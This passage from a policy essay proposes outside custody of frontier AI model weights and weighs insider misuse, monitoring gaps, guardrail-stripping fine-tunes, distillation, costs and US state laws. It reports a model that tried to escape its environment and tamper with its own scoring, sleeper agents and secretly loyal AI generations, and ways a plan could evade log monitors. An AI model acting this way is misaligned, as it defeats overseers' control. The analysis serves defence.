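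An executive who uses a model through approved machines is in much the same position as the adviser. The weights file never moves, so the custodian receives no transfer request that it could refuse.

### Harmful use of an approved machine

Anthropic has already had a small incident that a custodian guarding its weights would probably not have noticed, because nobody took any weights. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models, which was available that way for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic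 contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

A custodian's approval has to cover the filters as well as the weights file, because the same file can be two very different products. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 has broader filters and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 goes only to invited organisations. A custodian that approved releases by file alone could not tell them apart.

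Even with the right filters, somebody outside the laboratory needs to see how insiders use the model. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, the industry should have controls to stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing its internal usage rules. Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry recommendations if other companies do not. Its safety roadmap sets a goal of keeping central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and having AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. Stix and colleagues suggest tiers of access to internal models, with a board to oversee decisions about their use and a team to monitor it. These measures are sensible, but a chief executive could weaken any that exist only inside the company. A law would have to require the company to send a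 copy of its usage log to an outside reader, who would then have a power that no financial custodian has.

Logs also have gaps, and people do not always read them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources. In April 2026, a model reached real computer systems during a security test. US Rep. Casar's office complained to Anthropic that the incident went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

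A thousand copies of a model, each writing 100 tokens a second, produce about 260 billion tokens in 30 days, which is more than people could read. Software would have to do most of the reading, and it should preferably come from another company, because otherwise the executive's own staff would have trained it. The software would still struggle to detect a plan split into tasks that look like ordinary office work, such as a poll analysis, a summary of election law and a hundred draft speeches.

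### Fine-tuned versions

A law could not forbid all fine-tuning that removes a model's guardrails, because laboratories have legitimate uses for the resulting models. In its account of the security-test incidents, Anthropic says it sometimes uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack the model's safety training, in testing.

A custodian could treat the result of every fine-tuning run as a new model, with its own key and register entry, so that nobody could use it without a new release. This needs little more than ordinary custody. But a fine-tuning request may not reveal what the run will produce. For example, a set of 10,000 medical conversations could include a few hundred examples that teach the model to comply with anything.

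Testing the altered model would be more reliable than reading the request to alter it. Before the new key is released, an approved program could run a fixed set of harmful prompts on the altered model. If the original refused 98 percent of them and the new version refuses 10 percent, the new version has lost most of its guardrails, whatever its label. The custodian would need the authority to test models and technical staff to keep the prompts secret and up to date.

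A laboratory might also serve an altered model under an approved name. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers on its live service come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault. This is encouraging, but Anthropic runs the check itself, so an outside examiner would need to run it independently and confirm that no private service bypassed it.

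### Loyalties trained in before the deposit

Anything a laboratory trains into a model before depositing the weights goes into custody with them. Forethought describes how a chief executive could exploit this by replacing employees with obedient AI systems, then ordering those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would build the same loyalty into its successor, until loyal systems were in the armed forces. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a trained aim until they have a chance to act on it, but a plot on this scale is still speculative.

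If someone tampered with a model during training, a fingerprint taken afterward would protect the tampered model just as well as an untampered one. The custodian's certificate might even make matters worse if buyers took it as a sign that the model was safe.

Forethought proposes auditing the model, its training data and the code that trained it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of how hard that is. The company trains its models partly by setting them tasks and scoring the results. In April 2026 it froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems, including some that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms. Anthropic was looking for honest mistakes, whereas someone planting a loyalty in a model would try to hide it.

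Bad training material can have large effects. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its restricted environment and was willing to tamper with its own scoring. But Anthropic chose those tasks because they were flawed, so the experiment does not show how much tainted material a normal training run could include without harm.

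An outside auditor would need access during training. The laboratory could send the custodian fingerprints of each batch of data and each version of the code, so that the laboratory could not substitute cleaner ones later. The auditor could then rerun parts of the training and compare the results, but this takes a lot of computing for what it finds. If a run has 100 equal stretches and somebody tampered with one, repeating five at random takes about 5 percent of the original computing and has a 5 percent chance of including the altered one. Searching all the data with software would cover more, provided the auditor knew roughly what to look for.

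### A second model

An executive could get around the custodian by training another model, which would require know-how, data and chips. Know-how is almost impossible to lock up. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading US company have broad access to its training methods and could probably reproduce them from memory. He considers the loss of even one kilobyte of the most important information significant. A two-terabyte model is two billion times larger, so a limit on outgoing data that protects the weights would not protect the methods. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends protecting critical AI software from insiders as well as outsiders if AI becomes able to improve itself rapidly. That would help protect code, but not methods that employees remember.

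Chips are harder to hide. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that a law cover large developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. An H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 4 × 10^14 in practice. At the practical rate, one chip would need almost 800 years to reach the threshold, and about 2,900 chips would need 100 days. But a laboratory with 300,000 such chips could hide the run, because it would use only about 1 percent of them.

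The law would therefore have to require laboratories and cloud companies to account for how their chips are used and to register any large training job before it starts. A body that held only keys would have neither the authority nor the information to control computing power in this way. The threshold for registration would also need regular revision because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

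### Imitation

Training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one takes much less computing than training one from scratch. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists this among the ways to attack an AI system. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls the danger "capability reconstruction" and counts it among seven kinds of risk in letting outside evaluators use a model. Insiders are probably better placed to do it than evaluators, because they usually have higher usage limits and may be able to see the probabilities behind each word, which are more useful for training a copy than the words alone.

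The cap on outgoing data would hardly slow them, since a hundred million words would use only 6 percent of a 10-gigabyte daily allowance.

Per-person quotas would work better. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 800 days to read a hundred million words, so an account that collects that much in a month is almost certainly passing the text to a machine. Legitimate automated research also produces text on this scale, so it would need separate accounts with registered purposes. Someone outside the laboratory would have to check the quotas, and would again need the usage log to do so.

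### What strict security has cost so far

No laboratory appears to have published a figure for how much strict weight security slows its research. The closest evidence is Anthropic's experience. *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. The company has released many models since, so a two-person rule is at least bearable. But these controls had a narrower aim than custody would have, because Anthropic's policy for that level of security, quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, put sophisticated insiders out of scope.

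In April 2026 Anthropic began a larger effort, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotating some researchers into security and safeguards, and pausing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If the engineers spent two and a half months on this and each costs $500,000 a year, their time cost about $16 million, plus whatever the delayed features would have earned. Those assumptions are rough, and only part of the work concerned weights.

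One result was that fewer people and automated accounts had standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) had urged laboratories to give fewer people access to weights, and estimated that most of its urgent recommendations would take about a year.

Research is harder to secure than the public service. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that in February 2026 the company considered a pilot in which staff would use models only through programming interfaces, even for research and training, and never handle the raw weights. A custodian would require something similar. Anthropic chose other projects, including a small imitation of a highly secure research environment. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure the loss of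 productivity, but it gave no figure. It planned to move some of the systems that answer requests into isolated environments soon.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what the strictest protection would require of researchers. Nobody could write and run code interactively in the areas that hold weights, because all code there would first have to be tested and signed. Each area would have to fit in one building, and large transfers between buildings would go by encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might rule out training one model across several sites. Most experiments designed by AI systems would run outside these areas, which would save a lot of time.

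Their draft is meant to resist foreign states that might spend up to $1 billion on one operation, so it probably overstates the security that custody needs. For the same reason, Nevo's estimate that building full-scale data centres at this level of security would cost tens of billions of dollars probably overstates the cost of custody.

### Waiting, outages and mistakes

Approvals would take up less time than researchers might fear. Suppose 1,000 people work with weights in teams of eight, and each of the 125 teams renews its access every 90 days. The approvers would receive about ten requests a week. If each approval took two working days, a team that stopped work while it waited would lose about 3 percent of its time, and a team that applied early enough would lose none.

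Delays would disrupt unplanned work more. A researcher who notices something odd in a model wants to look at it immediately, and may have forgotten the idea behind it two days later. Code review could slow work even further. Someone who tries 20 small changes a day would manage only eight if each needed an hour of testing and signing, and safety research would slow down too. Letting researchers run unreviewed code inside a reviewed outer program, as discussed earlier, would avoid much of this delay.

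The custodian's service would also fail sometimes. At 99.9 percent uptime, it would be down for almost nine hours a year. A laboratory with $10 billion in annual revenue earns about $1.1 million an hour, so it would lose around $10 million a year at worst. The actual loss should be much smaller, because machines that already have a key can keep running through a short outage. A training run that needed to restart during an outage would have to wait, and at $2 an hour per chip, 100,000 idle chips cost $200,000 an hour. A second key service at another institution would cost far less than a long outage.

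Mistakes are harder to price. A custodian might lose a key, refuse a proper request just before a launch, or release a model to the wrong machine. The laboratory could face claims from customers whose service stopped. A custodian with $100 million in capital could not cover the loss of a model that cost $1 billion to train. Insurance and spare key shares would reduce this exposure.

The division of liability would also affect the custodian's behavior. A custodian liable only for delays would have an incentive to approve releases too readily, while one liable only for wrongful releases would have an incentive to stall. Capping damages for good-faith delays, with full liability for ignoring the release conditions, seems a reasonable compromise. The laboratory should remain responsible for harm that its model causes, because otherwise its executives could use the custodian's approval as a legal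 defense.

### Why executives would ask for exemptions

Even a small slowdown matters if it affects only one company. A company whose research runs 5 percent slower than a rival's falls about 18 days behind over a year. Nevo argues that a company puts itself at a disadvantage if it invests heavily in security and its rivals do not. In a July 2026 open letter, which Anthropic co-founder Clark reprinted, employees of AI companies wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself.

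AI companies' own policies tie their precautions to what competitors do. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risks from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment on the reasoning that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends a high level of security for models that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. This argument is probably true, though it is also convenient for companies that would rather not pay for precautions.

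Under a voluntary arrangement, an executive who hears that a rival will launch next week has a strong case for skipping the custodian once. Colleagues may agree, since their shares and jobs depend on keeping up. A law that slowed every laboratory by the same 5 percent would remove that argument, because no laboratory would fall behind by obeying it.

A binding rule also makes an exemption more valuable, because a company that alone receives one gains 18 days a year on its rivals. Executives would lobby for exemptions and interpret the rule as loosely as they could. The regulator could remove most of the reward by publishing every exemption and extending it to all companies at the same time. A company that persuaded the regulator to drop a pointless check would still benefit, along with its rivals.

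A US custody law would not slow competitors outside its reach, such as Chinese laboratories, and American executives would raise this objection at hearings. Freely downloadable models also weaken the case for custody. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* considers one of them, GLM 5.3, as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, locking up Mythos 5 would prevent little, because people could already do most of the same things with a downloaded model. It would make sense to require custody only for models clearly ahead of anything freely available, and to end the requirement for each one once public models catch up. This would also keep costs down.

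### One executive and four routes

Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model that appears more powerful than its best released one, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The rest of this case is invented. A chief executive at another laboratory wants to secretly use such a model for a private political project. A custodian holds the keys, and the group of two laboratory approvers and three outsiders described earlier decides on releases.

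**Taking the file.** The chief executive orders an administrator to copy the model to a drive, but the copy is encrypted. The chief executive then requests a readable copy "for disaster recovery". One of the laboratory's approvers signs, but two outsiders must also sign, and they refuse because an encrypted backup would serve the same purpose. Custody stops this attempt unless the chief executive has corrupted two outsiders or somebody made a readable copy before the custodian arrived.

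**Asking for a private login.** Next she asks for a version of the serving program that keeps no usage log, because she says her board papers are confidential. The custodian has never approved that program, so her request counts as a policy change, which takes 14 days and needs approval from all three outsiders. They turn it down. She then applies for ordinary research access, with filters and a log, and gets it two working days later. Custody has delayed her by more than two weeks and denied her privacy, but she can now use the model. If each question looks innocent, the filters may never stop her.

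**Borrowing someone else's access.** The laboratory's safety testers have permission to use a version of the model without guardrails for 90 days. She asks their team leader to run a few hundred prompts for her, supposedly for a board exercise. The people, program and machines are all approved, so the custodian releases the key as usual and can only record what happens. An outside reader who checked the log each week might wonder why a team that tests for chemical weapons was asking about the command structure of the National Guard. If nobody reads the log at the time, it may be useful only to prosecutors later. The team leader could also report her, and would have the evidence.

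**Imitating the model.** Finally, she has an assistant collect a hundred million words of the model's answers over a month and label them as evaluation data. A company owned by a friend rents some chips and uses the text to fine-tune a freely available model. Custody does not prevent this, because no covered file has moved and the new model is not on the register. A quota on the assistant's account would have exposed the collection within days. Requiring cloud companies to report large training jobs might not expose the training, since fine-tuning a downloaded model can take only a few dozen chips. The imitation would be weaker than the original, but she could use it without filters, approvers or a log.

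## Writing the duty into law

The hypothetical chief executive never tried to dismiss the custodian, which would have been her easiest option if the arrangement had been a contract between two companies. A law could remove that option. The custody rule is the obvious starting point for such a law, though its legal basis suits weights less well than its safeguards do.

### How the custody rule binds

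Section 206(4) of the Investment Advisers Act forbids fraudulent, deceptive or manipulative practices by advisers. It also lets the SEC define those practices and prescribe ways to prevent them. The custody rule uses both powers, so an adviser without the required safeguards commits fraud even if no client money is missing. A federal appeals court held in 1992 that the SEC does not have to prove intent to deceive under this section. The SEC can therefore act before a theft if it checks the adviser in time, though it did not do so with Galois Capital.

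It makes sense to treat poor safekeeping as fraud when an adviser has promised to look after somebody's savings, but a laboratory that keeps its own weights on its own servers deceives nobody. A weights statute would therefore have to make it illegal to possess a readable copy of a covered model outside the custodian's control. American law already treats enriched uranium in a similar way. Congress has let private companies own it since 1964, but they still need a licence to possess it, and the regulator can act against an unlicensed holder who has harmed no one.

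The Advisers Act gives the SEC power over advisers. Banks answer to banking regulators, so the custody rule affects them mainly through their customers' advisers, who must choose a qualifying institution and inquire whether it sends statements. The 2023 proposal would also have required advisers to get written promises from custodians. The Investment Adviser Association objected that the SEC was trying to "deputize" advisers to police companies outside its own jurisdiction. Advisers had generally failed to get custodians to change their terms, even when SEC staff guidance called for it. The association added that the SEC could not enforce the promises directly, while an adviser could get into trouble over the conduct of a bank it did not control.

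The association proposed still requiring a qualified custodian but making the adviser responsible only for its own internal controls. It said that if the SEC wanted minimum standards for custodians, the agency should study the matter first and work with the regulators who supervise custodians. It added that those standards should also protect investors who have no adviser.

The advisers' trade body had a stake in the outcome, since advisers would have had to do the extra work, but its legal point is sound. That point is even stronger for weights, because a weights custodian would start with no supervisor and a laboratory has little reason to make its own custodian stricter. The statute should therefore bind both companies directly, requiring the laboratory to give up its readable copies and the custodian to refuse improper requests.

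### No client to protect

An adviser's client owns the assets, reads the statements and can sue, but the custody rule itself is little help in a lawsuit. The Supreme Court decided in 1979 that clients cannot claim damages under the Advisers Act, though they can cancel the advisory contract and recover their fees. Clients seeking to recover losses usually sue under state law, for breach of contract or breach of the adviser's duty to them.

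When an executive copies a laboratory's weights, nobody outside the company loses property, so the custodian has less incentive to prevent it. The Investment Adviser Association argued that privately issued securities are difficult to steal because a transfer needs the issuer's consent, and the issuer has a strong interest in keeping the register accurate. A weights custodian has no comparable interest in refusing a release. The law would have to create one by deciding for whose benefit the custodian acts and who can sue it.

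The table compares four candidates. It applies general principles of US law, since no statute has settled the question for weights.

| Beneficiary | Reports it could receive | How it could enforce the duty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A short published summary | Lawsuits by individuals, or by a state attorney general for everyone | Someone with no injury of their own can rarely sue in federal court |
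| Shareholders | A note in the company's accounts | A lawsuit on the company's behalf | They may profit if the company evades the rule, and a founder may control the votes |
| The board | Full statements from the custodian | Dismissing the chief executive | The chief executive may outlast the directors |
| A regulator | Full statements, including refused requests | Orders, fines and court action | It answers to a government that may want the weights |

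OpenAI's board showed how weak a board can be. Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* how the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days Microsoft had offered him a job, and nearly 670 of about 700 employees had threatened to follow him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. By November 22 he was back, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him remained on the new board. A custodian reporting to OpenAI's board would have had a different board to report to within a week. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board safety committee. Such a committee would be a useful recipient of the custodian's statements, but it should not be the only one.

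Shareholders are an even worse choice. The state laws discussed below expressly exclude a fall in share value from the property damage they address, which suggests that their drafters did not have investors in mind.

Charity law offers a better answer, because a charitable trust also has no client. Its money is for the public or some part of it, and no individual owns a share, so the state's attorney general can sue trustees who misuse it. A weights statute could name the public as beneficiary in the same way. A regulator would receive the full statements, and the attorney general of any state where the laboratory does business could sue if the regulator did nothing. The custodian should also have the right to sue, because it may be the first to notice that a laboratory has bypassed it.

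### What the laws of 2026 require

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier developers. None of the three requires outside custody.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

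The word "internal" helpfully covers the company's own staff. But the company decides what it authorises, and it could well regard a copy ordered by the chief executive as authorised. A company that discovers an unauthorised copy must report it as a critical safety incident only if the copying has caused death, injury or a catastrophe of a kind the law lists. The listed kinds are help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control. An executive who personally directed a model to plan a seizure of power would be supplying the human oversight, so the plan might not count as a listed catastrophe.

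SB 53 is better on reports from staff. Companies must let employees responsible for dealing with the risk of safety incidents raise concerns anonymously, and must show those reports to officers and directors every quarter, but may withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. An administrator whom the chief executive orders to copy a model might not be one of those employees. California's general whistleblower law would protect that administrator for reporting a breach of the law, so a custody statute would help by making the copying illegal.

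New York's law takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it uses California's wording for the safety framework and, like California's law, treats stolen weights as a reportable incident only after death or injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, reporting, disclosure and rulemaking, but none on custody. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That department already licenses trust companies, including several that hold crypto, so one agency will have both AI specialists and supervisors of custodians.

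Illinois went furthest towards an outside check. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law requires annual independent audits, which the other two laws do not. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, describes how the audits would work from 2028. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls.

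This resembles the accountant's report on a custodian's controls, except that there is no custodian. The auditor would check whether the laboratory had followed a framework it wrote itself. If that framework let the chief executive approve copies of the weights without anyone else's agreement, copies approved that way would pass the audit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), published an outline for federal legislation at the end of November. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the industry as a whole. They do not include outside custody. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei calling for strong security for model weights, but in a passage about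 keeping American technology from China.

Parts of the outline would still fit well with custody. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. A company that had readable weights could secretly disobey such an order, but a custodian could enforce it by withholding the key. The embedded evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access", so they could also do the outside review of usage logs that custody requires.

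The outline's prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a Columbia University professor told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

### What a custody statute would have to settle

The existing laws provide some ready-made parts. A drafter would have to decide at least the following:

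- **Which models.** The California and Illinois texts set the line at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than Anthropic's June 2026 proposal. At the practical chip speed assumed earlier, that means about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. A computing threshold is easy to apply before training starts, but it would miss most distilled models. The statute could use computing power to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which need a custodian. SB 53 already requires a state department to review its definitions every year and to prefer ones that outsiders can verify.
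- **When custody begins.** SB 53 covers a company that has started training and intends to pass the threshold. A custody law could use the same trigger and require the custodian's encryption to be working before the first checkpoint. It also needs a margin, because later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 6 × 10^24 crosses the line only at the end, when dozens of people may have copies. Starting custody at half the threshold would prevent most such surprises.
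- **Who may be a custodian.** A licence would have to cover independence, staff vetting, technical tests and a plan for failure. It would also take time. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), an opinion column, complains that the Illinois law calls for "a profession that does not exist", and Illinois allowed almost 18 months between signature and the first audits. Custodians would need longer, because they have to build something. The engrossed Illinois bill makes each large developer pay a share of the state's costs, which could serve as a model for the levy suggested earlier.
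- **Penalties.** California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than an hour's revenue for a laboratory with $10 billion a year. The engrossed Illinois bill allows $3 million for a repeat. Anthropic's June proposal would tie penalties to global annual revenue, Quartz (2026) reported, and at 1 percent the same laboratory would owe $100 million. Even that might not deter somebody who wanted the weights to gain political power. The executive who orders an illegal copy should face prison and a ban from running a laboratory, while an administrator who promptly reports the order should face neither.
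- **Trade secrets.** The owner of a trade secret can lose legal protection by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The statute should say that a deposit with the custodian does not count as disclosure, and should exempt the custodian's records from public information requests. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. But the regulator must see everything. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, even the attorney general receives the audit report with the developer's redactions, which would be unacceptable for a list of key releases.

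### Whether the government would have to pay

The takings clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. No court appears to have considered whether a custody duty for weights would be a taking, so any prediction has to rest on cases about other kinds of property.

Trade secrets can be property for this purpose. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company challenged a law that let the government use and disclose safety data the company had submitted in order to sell pesticides. The Supreme Court held that this could be a taking of data submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not of data submitted after the law changed, because the company then knew the terms. A laboratory that started training a model after a custody statute passed would also know the terms, although later decisions make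 it unsafe to assume that notice alone defeats a claim. Owners of models that existed before the statute would have a stronger case.

A laboratory would probably rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a right to some of the proceeds. A law that made laboratories surrender their files to a government agency would look similar.

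If the custodian held only a key, the laboratory would keep its files, its ownership and all its revenue. A court would then be more likely to treat custody as ordinary regulation and weigh the cost to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Using a private custodian would also help the government's case, since the government itself would hold nothing. The government could still lose, because the power to exclude others from property, and to use it without asking permission, is a large part of ownership.

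If the government lost in court, it would usually have to pay compensation, but the law would stand. If custody reduced the value of a $1 billion model by 2 percent, the compensation might be around $20 million. Losing a key could destroy the model's entire value, which is another reason to require spare key shares. The statute could reduce the risk further by giving laboratories a year or so to bring existing models into custody. Many of those models would be obsolete by then, but any model without guardrails should go into custody immediately.

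### Who may change the access rules

Under SB 53, a developer can rewrite its own framework, and if the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This is reasonable for a document that describes the company's methods, but it would not work for a rule meant to restrain the people who run the company. An executive could lower the number of required approvers, copy the weights the next day, and publish the explanation weeks later.

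Giving a regulator broad discretion is not a complete answer either, because it can later loosen its own rules. The SEC tightened the custody rule in 2009 and proposed to loosen it in 2026. Rulemaking also favours those who submit comments. The SEC received more than 1,300 letters about its 2009 amendments, most of them from businesses that the changes would affect, and some 1,100 were form letters or close copies from small advisory firms. Investors at least had a direct interest in replying. In a rulemaking on model weights, a handful of laboratories would have excellent lawyers to argue for them, while members of the public would have no equivalent of an account statement to remind them that the rules concerned them.

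The law should therefore fix the few points that matter most: no readable copy of the weights may exist without an outsider's consent, the laboratory may not dismiss that outsider, and neither side may change these terms alone. Quorums, time limits and data caps could go into regulations, which the regulator could amend after public notice. Temporary changes that tightened access could take effect at once, but any change that loosened it would have to wait for public notice.

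Under another clause, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. That exception would be dangerous in a state custody law, because a chief executive and a friendly agency could bypass the custodian by signing a contract, possibly a classified one. A federal statute would avoid the conflict with state law, but it should also bar procurement contracts from waiving the duty.

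### Starting without a law

A laboratory could already hire a custodian by contract, but its leaders could usually end the contract by giving notice. They could also ask to amend it, and a custodian that depended on their fees would find it hard to refuse. Requiring a third party, such as a charity, to consent to any change would make this more difficult. But a charity that had lost no money would have little to claim in damages, and somebody might copy the weights before it could persuade a judge to order the laboratory to honour the contract.

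SB 53 gives large developers a way to back a custody commitment with state law, without new legislation. The law requires them to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that wrote third-party custody into its framework would break the law if it ignored the custodian. From 2028, the Illinois auditors could also check whether the developer was keeping this commitment. The developer could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish its reasons, and employees and journalists would notice. This safeguard is weak, but stronger than a private contract.

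There is a good case for starting with a voluntary pilot. Nobody has run a trillion-weight model under an outside custodian, measured the delays or trained the staff. A mistake in a pilot would inconvenience one company, while the same mistake in a statute could stop every frontier model in the country. A laboratory that volunteers also has no takings claim. Finance took a similar path. When the SEC made qualified custodians compulsory in 2003, they were mostly the kinds of institution that clients and advisers already customarily used. California's legislature also relied on voluntary practice. It found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry norm, and that a mandate was necessary because not all of them reported consistently.

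Custody could also start with only some models or some powers. A custodian might first hold the keys only to versions without guardrails, which few people need and which are the most dangerous in an executive's hands. Or, for the first six months, it might receive a copy of every log but have no veto.

The main argument against a voluntary start is that the executives who most need restraining are the least likely to volunteer. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help with research on its successors, and has delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Yet Amodei, writing about safety in general, says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. With custody, the defector could be one person inside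 a participating company.

A pilot could also make a law less likely. Companies could cite it as proof that legislation was unnecessary and use the custodian's name to reassure customers, as Madoff used the SEC's examinations. If the volunteers ran 5 percent slower than their rivals, they might drop out just as the models became dangerous enough for custody to matter.

It seems best to start with a pilot, provided that Congress first sets the date when custody becomes mandatory. Laboratories would then have a reason to find faults early, and could not prolong the pilot by reporting that it needed more time. Two years might be enough to license custodians and test the service on real work. The pilot should include at least one model that researchers use every day, because a retired model could spend two years in custody without a single urgent request.
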